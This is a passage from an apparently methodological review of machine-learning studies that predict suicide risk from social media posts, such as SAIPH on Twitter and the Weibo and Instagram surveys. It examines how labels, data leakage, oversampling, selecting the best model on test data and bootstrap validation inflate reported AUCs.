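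SAIPH uses nine small neural networks to rate each tweet for depression, anxiety, stress, loneliness, hopelessness, insomnia and feeling like a burden. Each network works from the words in the tweet and has a single hidden layer of 20 units, so SAIPH is not deep learning in the usual sense. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then turns the ratings and a general measure of positive or negative tone into one risk score. The researchers checked the nine networks by having them rate the wording of standard psychological questionnaires. This tested whether the networks recognised statements about problems such as loneliness or stress, but not whether they could identify people who had those problems.

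The test used only tweets from at least one day before the tweet that expressed ideation, and left out the week after any earlier such tweet. SAIPH therefore had to forecast the expression of suicidal thoughts and could not simply recognise it. On 277 new users with 830 such tweets, its AUC was 0.88. Three other results put this figure in context:

- For the 132 users who expressed ideation only once, the AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.90 for those who did so repeatedly. Repeat cases may be easier because traces of an earlier crisis remain in later tweets, as Roy and colleagues acknowledge.
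- When they trained the model on data from before August 2018 and tested it on later users, the AUC was 0.83.
- The measure of positive or negative tone alone reached 0.74.

The 0.80 figure is the best guide to how well SAIPH predicts a first disclosure, but that means predicting who will tweet about suicidal thoughts rather than who will have them.

SAIPH was better at identifying which users would express suicidal ideation than when they would. Its AUC still averaged about 0.8 when the researchers used tweets from random starting points up to four months before the disclosure, so a high score mostly reflected something lasting about the user. To predict timing, they compared each person's scores with that person's own average. An unusual run of high-scoring tweets was associated with about seven times the odds of expressing ideation within the next ten days.

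Roy and colleagues also looked at deaths. In the tweets of nine celebrities who had died by suicide, high scores became more frequent about 20 days before death. The study did not include similar celebrities who had not died, so it is unknown how often scores rise this way without a suicide following. In 92 US counties, average scores from 2019 correlated weakly with suicide rates from 2017. Like the earlier comparison of US states, this correlation does not show that the model can identify individuals at risk.

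### SAIPH and survey answers

Kaminsky, McQuaid and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning–Based Suicide Risk Prediction Model for Suicidal Trajectory on Social Media*, applied SAIPH to people who had answered questions about suicidal thoughts and agreed to share their tweets. They studied 159 students at Carleton University in Ottawa, with an average age of 19, and 307 people from a Canadian survey about the COVID-19 pandemic, with an average age of 49. The study was presented as an independent validation and used new data, but Zachary Kaminsky was also an author of the original SAIPH paper. The outcome was the answer to a single question about suicidal thoughts in the past seven days, scored from 0 to 3.

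In the preprint, Kaminsky and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.71 for the students and 0.87 for the pandemic group, using two weeks of tweets to identify people who gave the most severe answer. The 95% confidence interval for the students ran from 0.47 to 0.96, so the result is compatible with anything from guessing to near-perfect prediction. For the pandemic group it ran from 0.74 to 0.99, which is better evidence that the model works, though the estimate is still imprecise. In the published paper, Kaminsky and colleagues moved the AUCs to a supplement and advised interpreting them with caution because so few people had high scores.

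The published analysis instead tested whether SAIPH scores rose with the 0-to-3 answers. They did in both groups, but only in combination with how often people tweeted, since scores based on more tweets tracked the answers better. The researchers tried many time windows without correcting for the number of tests. In the pandemic group, the link was not significant with two to eleven days of tweets. It was significant in both groups with windows of 12 to 16 days and with windows longer than 42 days. The scores were associated with stress but not with depression or anxiety, although SAIPH includes separate networks for both.

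Some people also answered the pandemic survey more than once. When two surveys were no more than two weeks apart, a rise in someone's SAIPH score was correlated with a rise in their suicidal thoughts (r = 0.27). Only 35 of the 109 people in this analysis changed their answer.

Kaminsky and colleagues then used the score to track what happened after 471 tweets expressing suicidal thoughts. Average scores fell over the next three weeks when someone had replied within 72 hours. This finding is encouraging but weak, because average scores in the final week were 0.72 with a reply and 0.74 without, and people who receive replies may already have more support. SAIPH scores are also only modestly linked to survey answers, so a difference of 0.02 may not reflect any change in suicidal thoughts.

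### Weibo surveys

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Suicide Risk and Emotional Distress in Chinese Social Media*, surveyed 974 Weibo users with the Suicide Probability Scale, a 36-item questionnaire. They used the Chinese version of LIWC to count the words in each person's posts by category, and trained a support vector machine to identify the roughly 190 people with high scores. The AUC was 0.48, no better than guessing. It reached 0.61 only among the 117 people who said they had told someone on Weibo that they wanted to end their lives.

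The figure of 0.61 overstates how well the method could do on its own, because the researchers already knew from asking people who belonged to the group of 117. A tool that read only public posts would first have to find these people, and the classifier that Cheng and colleagues trained to do so had an AUC of 0.56. The 95% confidence interval around 0.61 ran from 0.51 to 0.72.

The earlier paper *Identifying Chinese Microblog Users With High Suicide Probability* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2015) appears to use the same survey. Its sample was 909 respondents who had each written more than 100 posts, 144 of whom were classed as high-risk. The models used word counts and profile information, such as the share of posts written at night. In the best trial, the model found 82% of the high-risk users but flagged 64% of all users. Averaged over five trials, logistic regression found 62% of the high-risk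 users by flagging 59% of all users, and a random forest found 68% by flagging 65%, so both did only slightly better than choosing the same number of users at random.

Later work on Weibo predicted questionnaire scores instead of dividing people into two groups. *Suicide Possibility Scale Detection via Sina Weibo Analytics* (Gu, Chen and Liu, 2022) predicted scores on four parts of such a questionnaire, including hopelessness and suicidal ideation, and reported a validity of at least 0.34 for each. If that figure is a correlation, the weakest prediction accounts for about 12% of the variance in people's scores.

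Several English-language studies have linked frequent use of "I" and "me" to distress, but Cheng and colleagues found no such link in Chinese. They suggest that the first person in Chinese can imply belonging to a group. A model trained on English posts may therefore need retraining, as well as translation, before it works in another language.

### Instagram and an early Twitter study

The Instagram studies reached AUCs of about 0.76 with very small samples. García-Martínez and colleagues describe two analyses, evidently of the same 52 people, who were mostly girls and had an average age of 16.6. About half had current suicidal thoughts, and the others had had them in the past. The later analysis combined many machine learning models and had an AUC of 0.755. A study in Hawaii used text, images and account information from 142 users, 33 of whom had current suicidal thoughts. Its model had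 an AUC of 0.76 and identified 17 of those 33, while wrongly flagging about nine of the other 109.

Because the samples are so small, the AUCs have margins of error of about 0.13 for the 52 adolescents and 0.10 for the Hawaii study, which is too wide to tell whether Instagram is a better source than Facebook. The prediction task in the adolescent study was harder than most, because everyone in it had a history of suicidal thoughts.

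In 2016, Braithwaite and colleagues reported the highest headline figure, with a model that classified 92% of 135 Twitter users correctly. But 118 of the 135 were not suicidal, so labeling everyone "not suicidal" would have been correct for 87% of them. The model classified 124 users correctly, six more than that method would have.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal (17) | 9 | 8 |
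| Not suicidal (118) | 3 | 115 |

Sensitivity was 53%, but with only 17 suicidal people, the true figure could plausibly be from about 28% to 77%. The positive predictive value was high, at 75%, but was based on only 12 flagged people.

The model was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about how often a person used certain kinds of words. It first classified people who often used words about achievement as not suicidal, which was correct for 72 of 73 people. Among the rest, it classified those who often used religious words as not suicidal, which was correct for 36 of 40. About half of the remaining 22 people were suicidal, so the tree worked mainly by identifying people who were probably not suicidal.

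Ophir and colleagues also found religious words among people correctly left unflagged, so two studies agree on that pattern, though both recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk. The evidence on achievement words is less consistent. Cheng and colleagues found that Weibo users with severe depression used more of them, not fewer. Depression is a different outcome, but the result is a reason to test Braithwaite's rule on other people before relying on it.

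### Who took part

The table lists the main results that used people's own answers as the outcome. The figures for women are approximate in some rows.

| Study | People | Cases | Women | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ophir and colleagues, general risk | 1,002 | 361 | 77% | 0.746 |
| Ophir and colleagues, high risk | 1,002 | 132 | 77% | 0.697 |
| Badian and colleagues | 841 | 92 | 83% | 0.720 |
| Kaminsky and colleagues, students | 159 | few | 67% | 0.71 |
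| Kaminsky and colleagues, pandemic survey | 307 | few | 64% | 0.87 |
| Cheng and colleagues, all respondents | 974 | 190 | not reported | 0.48 |
| Cheng and colleagues, subgroup | 117 | 51 | not reported | 0.61 |
| Instagram, adolescents | 52 | 25 | at least 79% | 0.755 |
| Instagram, Hawaii | 142 | 33 | 63% | 0.76 |
| Braithwaite and colleagues | 135 | 17 | 63% | not reported |

Women were the majority in every study that reported participants' sex. García-Martínez and colleagues point out that men report fewer suicidal thoughts and attempts than women but die by suicide considerably more often, so the samples contain relatively few of the people most likely to die. SAIPH's original data set was more balanced. Roy and colleagues estimated users' sex from their profiles and found similar AUCs for men (0.88) and women (0.85), which is some evidence that a model can work for both sexes.

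Paid online workers are also unusual. In the sample of Ophir and colleagues, 36% reported at least passive ideation, and they note that depression is more common on Mechanical Turk than in the general population. Such a sample supplies more cases to learn from, but they may differ from suicidal people elsewhere. Activity and consent requirements narrow the samples further. Badian and colleagues excluded everyone with fewer than 39 images, the median number, and in the pandemic survey only 307 of 4,298 people both had usable Twitter data and agreed to share it. The results provide little evidence about people who post rarely or who would refuse to link their account to a mental health questionnaire.

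### What the answers can show

People can hide suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire as well as on social media. Participants answered online, sometimes only a single question, and no clinician interviewed them afterward. If a participant hides suicidal thoughts from the researchers but their posts show distress, the model's correct prediction is counted as a mistake. Such errors tend to lower the AUC unless people hide the same things in both places, so the modest scores in these studies may understate what the models can detect. In contrast, labels assigned by someone reading the posts tend to raise the AUC of any model that uses the same text.

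García-Martínez and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in 13 of the 18 studies they reviewed and unclear in the other five. Those five include the four studies by Ophir, Badian, Kaminsky, Cheng and their colleagues, which all used questionnaire answers. The reviewers' main concerns across the field were small or unbalanced samples, possible data leakage and a lack of independent testing.

In most of these studies, researchers collected posts that people had written before completing the questionnaire and tried to infer their answers. This tests whether a model can detect a current or recent state. Kaminsky's study came closest to following people over time because it repeated its surveys, but these measured changes in suicidal thoughts and did not record later attempts or deaths.

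A prospective study would score people's posts and then follow those people to see who attempted suicide. Roy and colleagues consider such studies impractical because suicidal behaviour is rare. In the Ontario survey by Chan and colleagues, about 0.5% of people had made a plan or an attempt in the past year. At that rate, a sample as large as Ophir's would include about five such people after a year of follow-up, too few to train or test a model reliably. Researchers could recruit people at higher risk, such as patients who have recently left hospital, but would then need to test separately whether the model works for ordinary users.

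## Where the range of 0.61 to 0.95 comes from

The range of 0.61 to 0.95 comes from a sentence in the preprint by Badian and colleagues, who wrote that, according to recent reviews, machine learning studies had predicted suicide risk with AUCs in that range. The sentence refers to machine learning studies in general, and the larger of the two reviews it cites is mainly about patients. Because it follows a passage about social media and graphics processors, a reader could easily take it as a summary of deep learning on social media.

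*Social Media Images Can Predict Suicide Risk Using Interpretable Large Language-Vision Models* (Badian, Ophir and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the same study, no longer includes the sentence. It keeps the older figures of 0.56 to 0.58 and still cites both reviews as evidence of advances that followed "the social media and deep learning revolutions".

The AUCs of 0.56 to 0.58 are averages over hundreds of older results, while 0.61 and 0.95 are the lowest and highest figures from the newer research, each from a single study. Comparing an average with a range makes the newer research look both better and more varied than a like-for-like comparison would. The fair comparison for 0.58 is the average AUC of the newer studies, which Bernert and colleagues put at 0.81.

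### What the two reviews covered

Bernert and colleagues searched four medical, psychological and general science databases for work published up to 30 November 2018. Their rules allowed only journal articles in English, although they included a few conference papers. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, so the journal requirement probably excluded much of the deep learning research on social media. The search also ended before the first suicide studies that used BERT appeared.

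Most of the 87 studies in the review used clinical samples. Fifteen recruited from emergency departments or similar settings, 16 studied soldiers or veterans, and 12 looked for biological markers such as genes. Ten used data from social media users, though the review elsewhere counts 15 that analysed the language of social media users or posts.

The studies mostly used older methods. Bernert and colleagues list random forests, naïve Bayes (which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent), decision trees, regression and support vector machines as the main techniques. Six of the studies used more than 400 variables on samples of only 34 to 135 people, which makes it easy for a model to learn patterns that are only coincidences.

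In the 41 studies that reported an AUC, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.99, with a median of 0.82. The review also groups accuracy scores by type of study. The social media group averaged 84%, with a confidence interval of 74% to 94%, which is so wide that the group must have contained only about three studies.

The second review, by Burke, Ammerman and Jacobucci (2019), is smaller and older. It covers 35 articles published up to February 2018 and also considers self-injury without suicidal intent. Its search period falls entirely within that of Bernert and colleagues, so the two reviews do not independently confirm the same range.

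### The studies at the two ends

Two studies in Bernert and colleagues' table have the lowest AUC, 0.61. One is the Weibo survey by Cheng and colleagues, where 0.61 was the result for a subgroup of 117 people. The other, by Cook and colleagues (2016), analysed text from 1,453 people in a clinical sample.

The upper end is harder to explain, because the highest AUC in the table is 0.99, from a 2007 study of suicide attempts in 539 patients. Badian and colleagues do not say why their range stops at 0.95. One study in the table, by Anderson and colleagues (2015), has an AUC of 0.95. It used a text-mining program to find mentions of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in the notes of 15,761 patients, and compared the results with the diagnostic codes in the same records. Only 3% of the encounters involving suicidal ideation and 19% of those involving attempts had a corresponding code.

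That result is useful for hospitals that rely on codes to count cases. But finding what a clinician has already written down is not prediction, and the AUC for that task is little evidence of whether a model can recognise risk that nobody has recorded.

The table gives an AUC for only two of the studies recognisable as social media research. Cheng and colleagues' study, which used an older method, has an AUC of 0.61. The 2018 study by Coppersmith and colleagues, which used an LSTM with attention and had suicide attempts as its outcome, has an AUC of 0.94. The two studies also differ in platform, language and outcome, so the gap cannot be attributed to the neural network.

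Research without social media data has produced nearly the same spread. In *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, the 84 AUCs range from 0.588 to 0.987, with a median of 0.818. The range of 0.61 to 0.95 provides reasonable evidence that models combining many variables usually rank people much better than single risk factors do, at least on the researchers' own test data, but almost no evidence of what social media or deep learning added.

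### Machine learning against theories of suicide

In a 2021 meta-analysis of research published before May 2020, Schafer and colleagues compared theory-based and machine learning prediction more directly. The theory-based group had 264 results for factors drawn from four kinds of theory. Biological theories focus on causes in stress responses and brain chemistry. In hopelessness theory, depression leads to suicide through hopelessness. Ideation-to-action theories address both how suicidal thoughts begin and why some people act on them, and biosocial theory emphasises difficulty in regulating emotions. The machine learning group had 66 results from 18 studies, including Cheng and colleagues' Weibo survey.

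The pooled odds ratio across all outcomes was 1.74 for the theory-based factors and 18.09 for machine learning. Among the theories, ideation-to-action factors had the highest odds ratio, at 2.41, and biological factors did no better than chance, at 1.04.

A standard formula makes odds ratios roughly comparable to AUCs. It multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3 ÷ π (0.551) to estimate how many standard deviations separate the average scores of cases and non-cases. For ideation, the machine learning odds ratio of 13.84 has a logarithm of 2.63, which gives a gap of 1.45 standard deviations. That gap corresponds to an AUC of 0.85 if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The photo model's gap of 0.82 and AUC of 0.72 fit the same relation.

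| Outcome | Theory-based factors, approximate AUC | Machine learning, approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Attempts | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Deaths | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The figure for attempts is the least reliable. It averages 27 results, but only five of the machine learning studies had attempts as an outcome. Schafer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for multiple results from the same study. Without that adjustment, a study with many results has too much influence on the average, and the average looks more precise than it is. The seven results for deaths came from three studies.

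Schafer and colleagues also looked for publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals publish striking results and leave weak ones unpublished. Results from small studies vary more by chance, so if the weak ones go unpublished, the remaining small studies will show larger effects on average than the large studies. Using Egger's test, Schafer and colleagues found this pattern in both groups. A second method, trim and fill, removes the most extreme results until the rest look symmetrical, then estimates the average again.

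| | Results removed | Odds ratio before | Odds ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-based factors | 62 of 264 | 1.74 | 1.05 |
| Machine learning | 2 of 66 | 18.09 | 17.18 |

On these figures, publication bias could account for nearly all of the apparent success of the theory-based factors and very little of the success of machine learning. But the correction is rough. The corrected averages have much narrower confidence intervals than the originals, which is odd and suggests that the method of averaging also changed. Almost all of the variation between the machine learning results (98.7%) reflected real differences between studies, and when studies differ this much, a lopsided pattern in their results can have causes other than publication bias.

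Trim and fill also cannot detect every kind of missing study. Another 26 machine learning papers seemed to qualify but lacked the necessary numbers. Schafer and colleagues asked the researchers for these numbers but received them for only five papers. Nobody knows whether including the other 21 would have lowered the average.

The meta-analysis gives no sign that newer techniques improved prediction. Theory-based results got slightly but significantly better with year of publication, while machine learning results showed no significant improvement. With 18 studies, many published within a few years of each other, the analysis could easily have missed a modest trend.

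### The highest scores on social media

The best recent source for research on social media alone is the review by García-Martínez and colleagues, which includes studies published up to 2026. Eleven of its 18 studies reported an AUC, and the three that reached about 0.94 or more all used deep learning.

The multi-task convolutional network sorted Reddit users into urgent and non-urgent cases. Its suicide data covered 319 urgent and 319 non-urgent users from the Maryland collection, whose labels are ratings by people who read the posts. The researchers trained the network on other conditions at the same time, using matched groups of 319 people with and without a mental health diagnosis, and a set of 1,145 people that included 246 labelled as having post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 327 as having depression.

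To share what the network learned across these tasks, they tried hard sharing, where the tasks use the same layers, and soft sharing, where each task has its own layers but training keeps the weights similar. The best version relied mainly on the PTSD data, with added scores from Empath, a program that counts words by category. On the test set from a 2019 research competition, it found 90% of the urgent users, and 88% of the users it flagged were urgent. García-Martínez and colleagues give its AUC as 0.95 in one place and 0.96 in another.

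Its accuracy of 90% is far higher than that of Long and colleagues' networks on Maryland data, probably in large part because it sorted users into two groups instead of four levels. García-Martínez and colleagues point out that the equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent users also make the result hard to generalize to a real forum.

**ECHO-Net**, which classifies texts rather than people, has the highest AUC in the review, 0.995. Its 57,306 texts came from Twitter and existing collections of suicidal writing, and about half were suicidal. The model starts with BERTweet, a version of BERT trained on tweets. A recurrent network similar to an LSTM then reads the embeddings in both directions, and convolutional filters with gaps between the words they cover pick up patterns across longer stretches of text. An attention layer gives more weight to emotional language. The final component uses contrastive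 training, which generally pulls the embeddings of similar texts together and pushes others apart.

The researchers tested ECHO-Net by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the texts into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine. It had a sensitivity of 99.3%, a positive predictive value of 98.8% and an accuracy of 98.1%. These figures are inconsistent. If half the texts were suicidal, the sensitivity and positive predictive value would imply about 550 errors in the whole collection, but the accuracy implies about 1,090. The accuracy may be a misprint for 99.1%.

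The bigger doubt is about the labels. García-Martínez and colleagues rated all 18 studies on four possible sources of bias, and only ECHO-Net had a high risk of bias in how it defined the outcome. If the suicidal texts came from different collections than the ordinary ones, a model could learn to recognise the collection, as it can with the forums in the Kaggle data set.

**A hybrid of BERT, a convolutional network and a graph network** reached an AUC of 0.944. The graph network lets the model use information from related items as well as the item it is classifying. The posts and their labels came from two series of research competitions, eRisk and CLPsych. This result is the most credible of the three because the researchers put all of each user's posts in only one of the training, validation and test sets, and only 1,700 of the 17,200 posts expressed suicidal ideation.

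Its accuracy was 93.1%, but a program that never flagged a post would reach 90.1%. The reported F1 of 0.91 cannot be for the suicidal posts alone, because that would require an accuracy of at least 98%. It is probably an average weighted mostly toward the ordinary posts.

Some high scores in the review are not AUCs. For example, a model built from LSTMs had an F1 of 0.96 on 34,306 tweets. The researchers designed it to follow how a person's risk and protective factors change over time, but the tweets came from 32,558 users, so most users contributed only one. A model cannot learn how a person changed from a single tweet.

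### Social media studies side by side

The table lists the 11 studies with an AUC. For studies that tried several models, García-Martínez and colleagues reported the final or best one, so the figures tend to be favourable. The table adds the result for all of Cheng and colleagues' respondents.

| Study | Model | Outcome and label | Sample | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, Weibo | Support vector machine | High suicide probability, questionnaire | 974 users; subgroup of 117 | Each person tested in turn | 0.48; 0.61 in subgroup |
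| Ophir and colleagues, Facebook | Multi-task neural network | High and general risk, C-SSRS | 1,002 users | Five random splits | 0.697 and 0.746 |
| Badian and colleagues, Facebook photos | Logistic regression on CLIP scores | High risk, C-SSRS | 841 users | 1,000 random splits | 0.720 |
| Female adolescents and adults | XGBoost | Ideation or attempt, survey | 975 users | Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.74 |
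| Instagram, adolescents | Combination of several models | Current ideation, direct question | 52 users | Repeated ten-fold cross-validation | 0.755 |
| Instagram, Hawaii | Support vector machine | Current ideation, survey | 142 users | Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.76 |
| Kaminsky and colleagues, Twitter | Random forest (SAIPH) | Recent ideation, one survey question | 159 and 307 users | New groups of people | 0.71 and 0.87 |
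| Roy and colleagues, Twitter | Random forest (SAIPH) | Tweeting about ideation, psychiatrist's reading | 277 cases, 2,961 comparison users | New users | 0.88 |
| BERT and graph hybrid | Deep learning | Suicidal ideation, competition labels | 17,200 posts, 10% suicidal | Separate users | 0.944 |
| Multi-task convolutional network, Reddit | Deep learning | Urgent risk, readers' ratings | 638 users, half urgent | Competition test set | 0.95 |
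| ECHO-Net, Twitter and other texts | Deep learning | Suicidal text, existing labels | 57,306 texts, about half suicidal | Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.995 |

### Whether scores follow the model or the label

The first seven studies in the table used people's own answers as labels, and the last four used labels taken from what people wrote. The highest AUC in the first group is 0.87, and the lowest in the second is 0.88. This separation is not clear-cut, because the 0.87 is imprecise and the AUC of Roy and colleagues' model fell to 0.80 on first disclosures. Badian and colleagues also cite a study by Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues, without clinically validated labels, in which the AUC was 0.81 from text and 0.86 with images added.

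Among the studies that used people's own answers, the type of model seems to matter little. The Instagram support vector machine, XGBoost, the logistic regression on CLIP scores and the multi-task neural network all had AUCs between about 0.70 and 0.76. If deep learning alone produced AUCs above 0.9, there should be some sign of it in these results. But the samples are probably too small for a large network to show its full advantage, so deep learning might still do better with tens of thousands of participants.

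Among studies that took their labels from text, newer models tend to score higher. The three deep learning models beat Roy and colleagues' random forest, though the random forest had the harder task of forecasting a disclosure from earlier tweets. Studies in the review that reported F1 but not AUC show a similar pattern. A naïve Bayes classifier scored 0.71 on 785 Reddit posts annotated by psychiatrists, a support vector machine scored 0.85 on about 27,000 comments, and a version of BERT with added language features scored 0.93 on 2,400 tweets. Each used different data, though, and when researchers have run old and new architectures on the same posts, the newer ones have usually scored only a few points higher.

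Changing the label but not the model can make a much larger difference. Ernala and colleagues' schizophrenia models, which used no deep learning, reached 0.95 with one kind of proxy label and 0.76 with clinical diagnoses. The gap was smaller for SAIPH, which scored 0.88 against a psychiatrist's reading of tweets and 0.80 against the survey answers of Kaminsky's two groups combined.

The quality of the testing does not fully explain the gap either. García-Martínez and colleagues judged the risk of bias in the statistical analysis to be low in only three of the 18 studies. Two are the Facebook studies with C-SSRS labels, whose best AUCs are 0.72 and 0.746, and the third is the BERT and graph hybrid with competition labels, at 0.944. They also rated how well each study's participants and outcome matched the intended use of assessing individual social media users. Only the studies by Cheng and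 colleagues and by Kaminsky and colleagues raised little concern on that point, and neither scored above 0.9.

The label is therefore the better guide to why one study reports 0.72 and another 0.95. The evidence is indirect, because studies with text labels also tend to have larger samples, more balanced classes and newer models. A direct test would be to train one network twice on the same people's posts, once with labels from readers and once with the people's own questionnaire answers, and compare both versions against clinical interviews.

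## How test design raises reported accuracy

Test design, like labels, can produce high scores. Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches a model while researchers are building it. This raises the score without improving the model, so the score no longer shows how the model would do with new people. Other choices, such as testing on equal numbers of cases and non-cases, can raise scores without leakage.

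The most obvious mistake is testing a model on the same people whose data trained it. The earlier analysis of 52 mostly teenage Instagram users had this flaw. García-Martínez and colleagues list its 69% accuracy as "apparent" performance, meaning performance on the training data. In the later analysis, models were tested only on people whose data had not trained them, and accuracy was 70%. The scores are similar, but only the later one is evidence of how accurate a model would be for people outside the sample.

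### The same person in training and test

Most collections include several posts by the same person. Suppose researchers shuffle all the posts and put 80% in the training set. If someone wrote five posts and one of them is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. With this split, in a collection such as RSD-15K, which has more than eleven posts per person, nearly every test post would be by someone who also has posts in the training set.

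For example, a woman whom annotators rated at severe risk might mention her dog and her night shifts in most of her posts. If her posts are in both the training and test sets, the model can learn to associate dogs and night shifts with severe risk and use that association to classify her test posts correctly. The association would not help it classify other people's posts, and could cause false alarms for other dog owners who work nights. The effect should be strongest where every post is labelled with its author's rating, as in the version of the Maryland data that Long and colleagues used.

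Reported accuracy can be inflated when one person's posts appear in both the training and test sets. Splitting the data by person instead of by post prevents this. The Kaggle Reddit dataset cannot be split this way because it has no information about users. The inflation there may be modest, since the typical person in r/SuicideWatch posts only once or twice, but it cannot be measured.

### Duplicates and oversampling

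Duplicate posts cause the same problem when they appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test posts are also in the training set. A model that has memorized the training posts and labels 80% of unfamiliar posts correctly will get all 200 copies and 640 of the other 800 right. It will score 84%, although its accuracy on new posts is 80%.

People repost their own messages and may change a line when posting to several forums, so a search for exact matches will not find every copy. Merging collections adds more duplicates. According to its description, the Kaggle set covers r/SuicideWatch from 2008 to the start of 2021, so another collection from that forum and period is likely to share posts with it. A team that trains on one and tests on the other may wrongly believe it has tested the model on independent data.

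Researchers sometimes create the copies themselves through oversampling, a common technique that repeats rare cases until the classes are the same size. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are at risk. Including each of them nine times gives 900 posts in each class. If the researchers then shuffle everything and hold back a fifth for testing, the chance that an at-risk post in the test set has no copy in the training set is 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 400,000. A model that only memorised texts would find every at-risk post in this test but none among new posts. Artificial cases made by blending real ones cause the same problem, because a blend can carry part of a test case into the training set.

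Oversampling doesn't inflate reported accuracy if researchers split the data first and add copies only to the training part. Ghanadian's group took a similar approach in a 2025 study included in the review by García-Martínez and colleagues, adding 748 computer-written posts to part of the Maryland training data and testing the model on held-out Maryland users. With the added posts, accuracy rose from 87% to 88% and F1 from 0.87 to 0.91. These are small gains on a data set of 490 users, but the test used real people's posts, so it is much stronger evidence than the same model's 90% accuracy on artificial posts.

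### Choosing the best model on the test data

Researchers rarely try only one model. If they try twenty and report the best test score, part of that score is luck.

Choosing the best of several models by their test scores tends to inflate the reported AUC, especially when the test set is small. With 25 at-risk people and 25 others, the AUC of a useless model has a standard deviation of about 0.08 around 0.5. The best of 20 independent draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 20 useless models would have an AUC of about 0.5 + (1.87 × 0.08) = 0.65. With 2,500 people in each group, it would be about 0.515. Real models tested on the same people tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the inflation, but a small test set is still a poor basis for choosing the best model.

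The usual way to keep lucky results from inflating reported accuracy is to compare models on a third portion of the data, the validation set, and use the test set once, for the chosen model. Of the 72 papers in their review that described a validation method, Chancellor and De Choudhury found that 54 used cross-validation and 20 held back a separate blind test set. Cross-validation keeps training and test cases apart, but luck can still inflate the reported accuracy if researchers use the same scores to pick a model and to describe it. That is a real possibility, because most of the papers that explained their choice of algorithm had picked the best performer.

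The 52% sensitivity reported in the Hawaii study of Instagram is probably a little high. The researchers tested six classifiers, chose the one with the highest sensitivity among those with an acceptable positive predictive value, and reported its results from ten-fold cross-validation. With only 33 cases, each person found or missed changed the sensitivity by about three percentage points.

### Equal numbers of cases and non-cases

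Balancing the test set by dropping non-cases at random does not change the AUC on average, but it raises positive predictive value and F1.

The multi-task Reddit network's 90% sensitivity, 88% positive predictive value and 90% accuracy imply that a little under half of the test users were urgent and that specificity was about 90%. If the same network were tested on 1,000 users, 100 of them urgent, it would flag 90 of the urgent users and 90 of the other 900. Its positive predictive value would fall to 50% and its F1 from 0.89 to 0.64.

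Sometimes the only sign that a test set was balanced is in the reported figures. García-Martínez and colleagues describe a support vector machine trained on 27,007 comments from Chinese social media, 10.3% of them suicidal. They give its sensitivity and positive predictive value as 85% and its accuracy as 86%. If one in ten test comments had been suicidal, that sensitivity and positive predictive value would have produced an accuracy of about 97%. The figures fit well if the test had equal numbers of suicidal and non-suicidal comments, but then only about 40% of the comments the model flagged in the original mix would have been suicidal. Alternatively, the figures could be averages over both classes, but then the model was less accurate than a program that never flagged anything, which would have been right 89.7% of the time.

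Balancing the training set is often sensible, because a model trained on few positive cases may learn to ignore them. But the test set should have the same proportion of positive cases as the population in which the model will be used.

### The bootstrap and random forests

Setting aside test data is painful when a study has few cases. The optimism-corrected bootstrap is a method that lets researchers use everyone for both training and testing. "Optimism" here is the amount by which a model's score on its own training data exceeds its score on new data. The method estimates this amount and subtracts it:

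1. Train the model on the whole sample and score it on the same sample.
2. Draw a "bootstrap" sample by picking people at random from the original, putting each one back before the next pick, until the new sample is as large as the old. Some people appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.
3. Train a second model on the bootstrap sample. Score it on the bootstrap sample and on the original one, and take the difference as the optimism.
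4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds of times, and subtract the average difference from the score in step 1.

The weakness is in step 3, which uses the original sample in place of new data. About 63% of the people in that sample were also in the bootstrap sample, so the second model was trained on most of the people it is tested on. This matters little for a logistic regression with a few predictors, which cannot memorise individuals. A random forest can come much nearer to doing so because its trees can follow the training data closely.

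In the extreme case, a model memorizes everyone in its training data and gives everyone else the same middling score. Its AUC is 1 on the training data and 0.5 on new people. When the model from step 3 is tested on the original sample, it ranks a pair correctly if either person was in its training data and ties them if neither was. Each person has a 0.368 chance of having been left out, so 0.368 × 0.368, or 13.5%, of pairs are ties, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore 1 − 0.068 = 0.93, and the estimated optimism is 0.07. Subtracting that from 1 gives a "corrected" AUC of 0.93, far above the 0.5 the model would achieve on new people.

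In *Evidence of Inflated Prediction Performance*, Jacobucci, Littlefield and colleagues (2021) pointed out that many of the suicide studies in which machine learning beat traditional linear models had paired random forests with the optimism-corrected bootstrap. They used a simulation and a real example to show that this pairing gives highly inflated estimates. With proper validation, they found no advantage for machine learning over linear models. If some of the studies that Schafer and colleagues pooled used the pairing, part of the large advantage for machine learning in that meta-analysis is an artefact.

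In *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) later measured the inflation in reported accuracy. They trained random forests on records of 9.6 million mental health visits at seven US health systems between 2009 and 2014, with more than a hundred predictors per visit. The models predicted suicide within 90 days of a visit, which occurred after 2,318 visits, or 24 per 100,000. They estimated the models' performance in three ways, then checked the estimates on 3.75 million visits from 2015 to 2017.

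| Training data and method of estimation | Estimated AUC | AUC on later visits | Estimated sensitivity, top 10% of scores | Sensitivity on later visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the patients, tested on the other half | 0.846 | 0.814 | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| All patients, cross-validation | 0.832 | 0.811 | 50.5% | 53.0% |
| All patients, optimism-corrected bootstrap | 0.878 | 0.811 | 63.2% | 53.0% |

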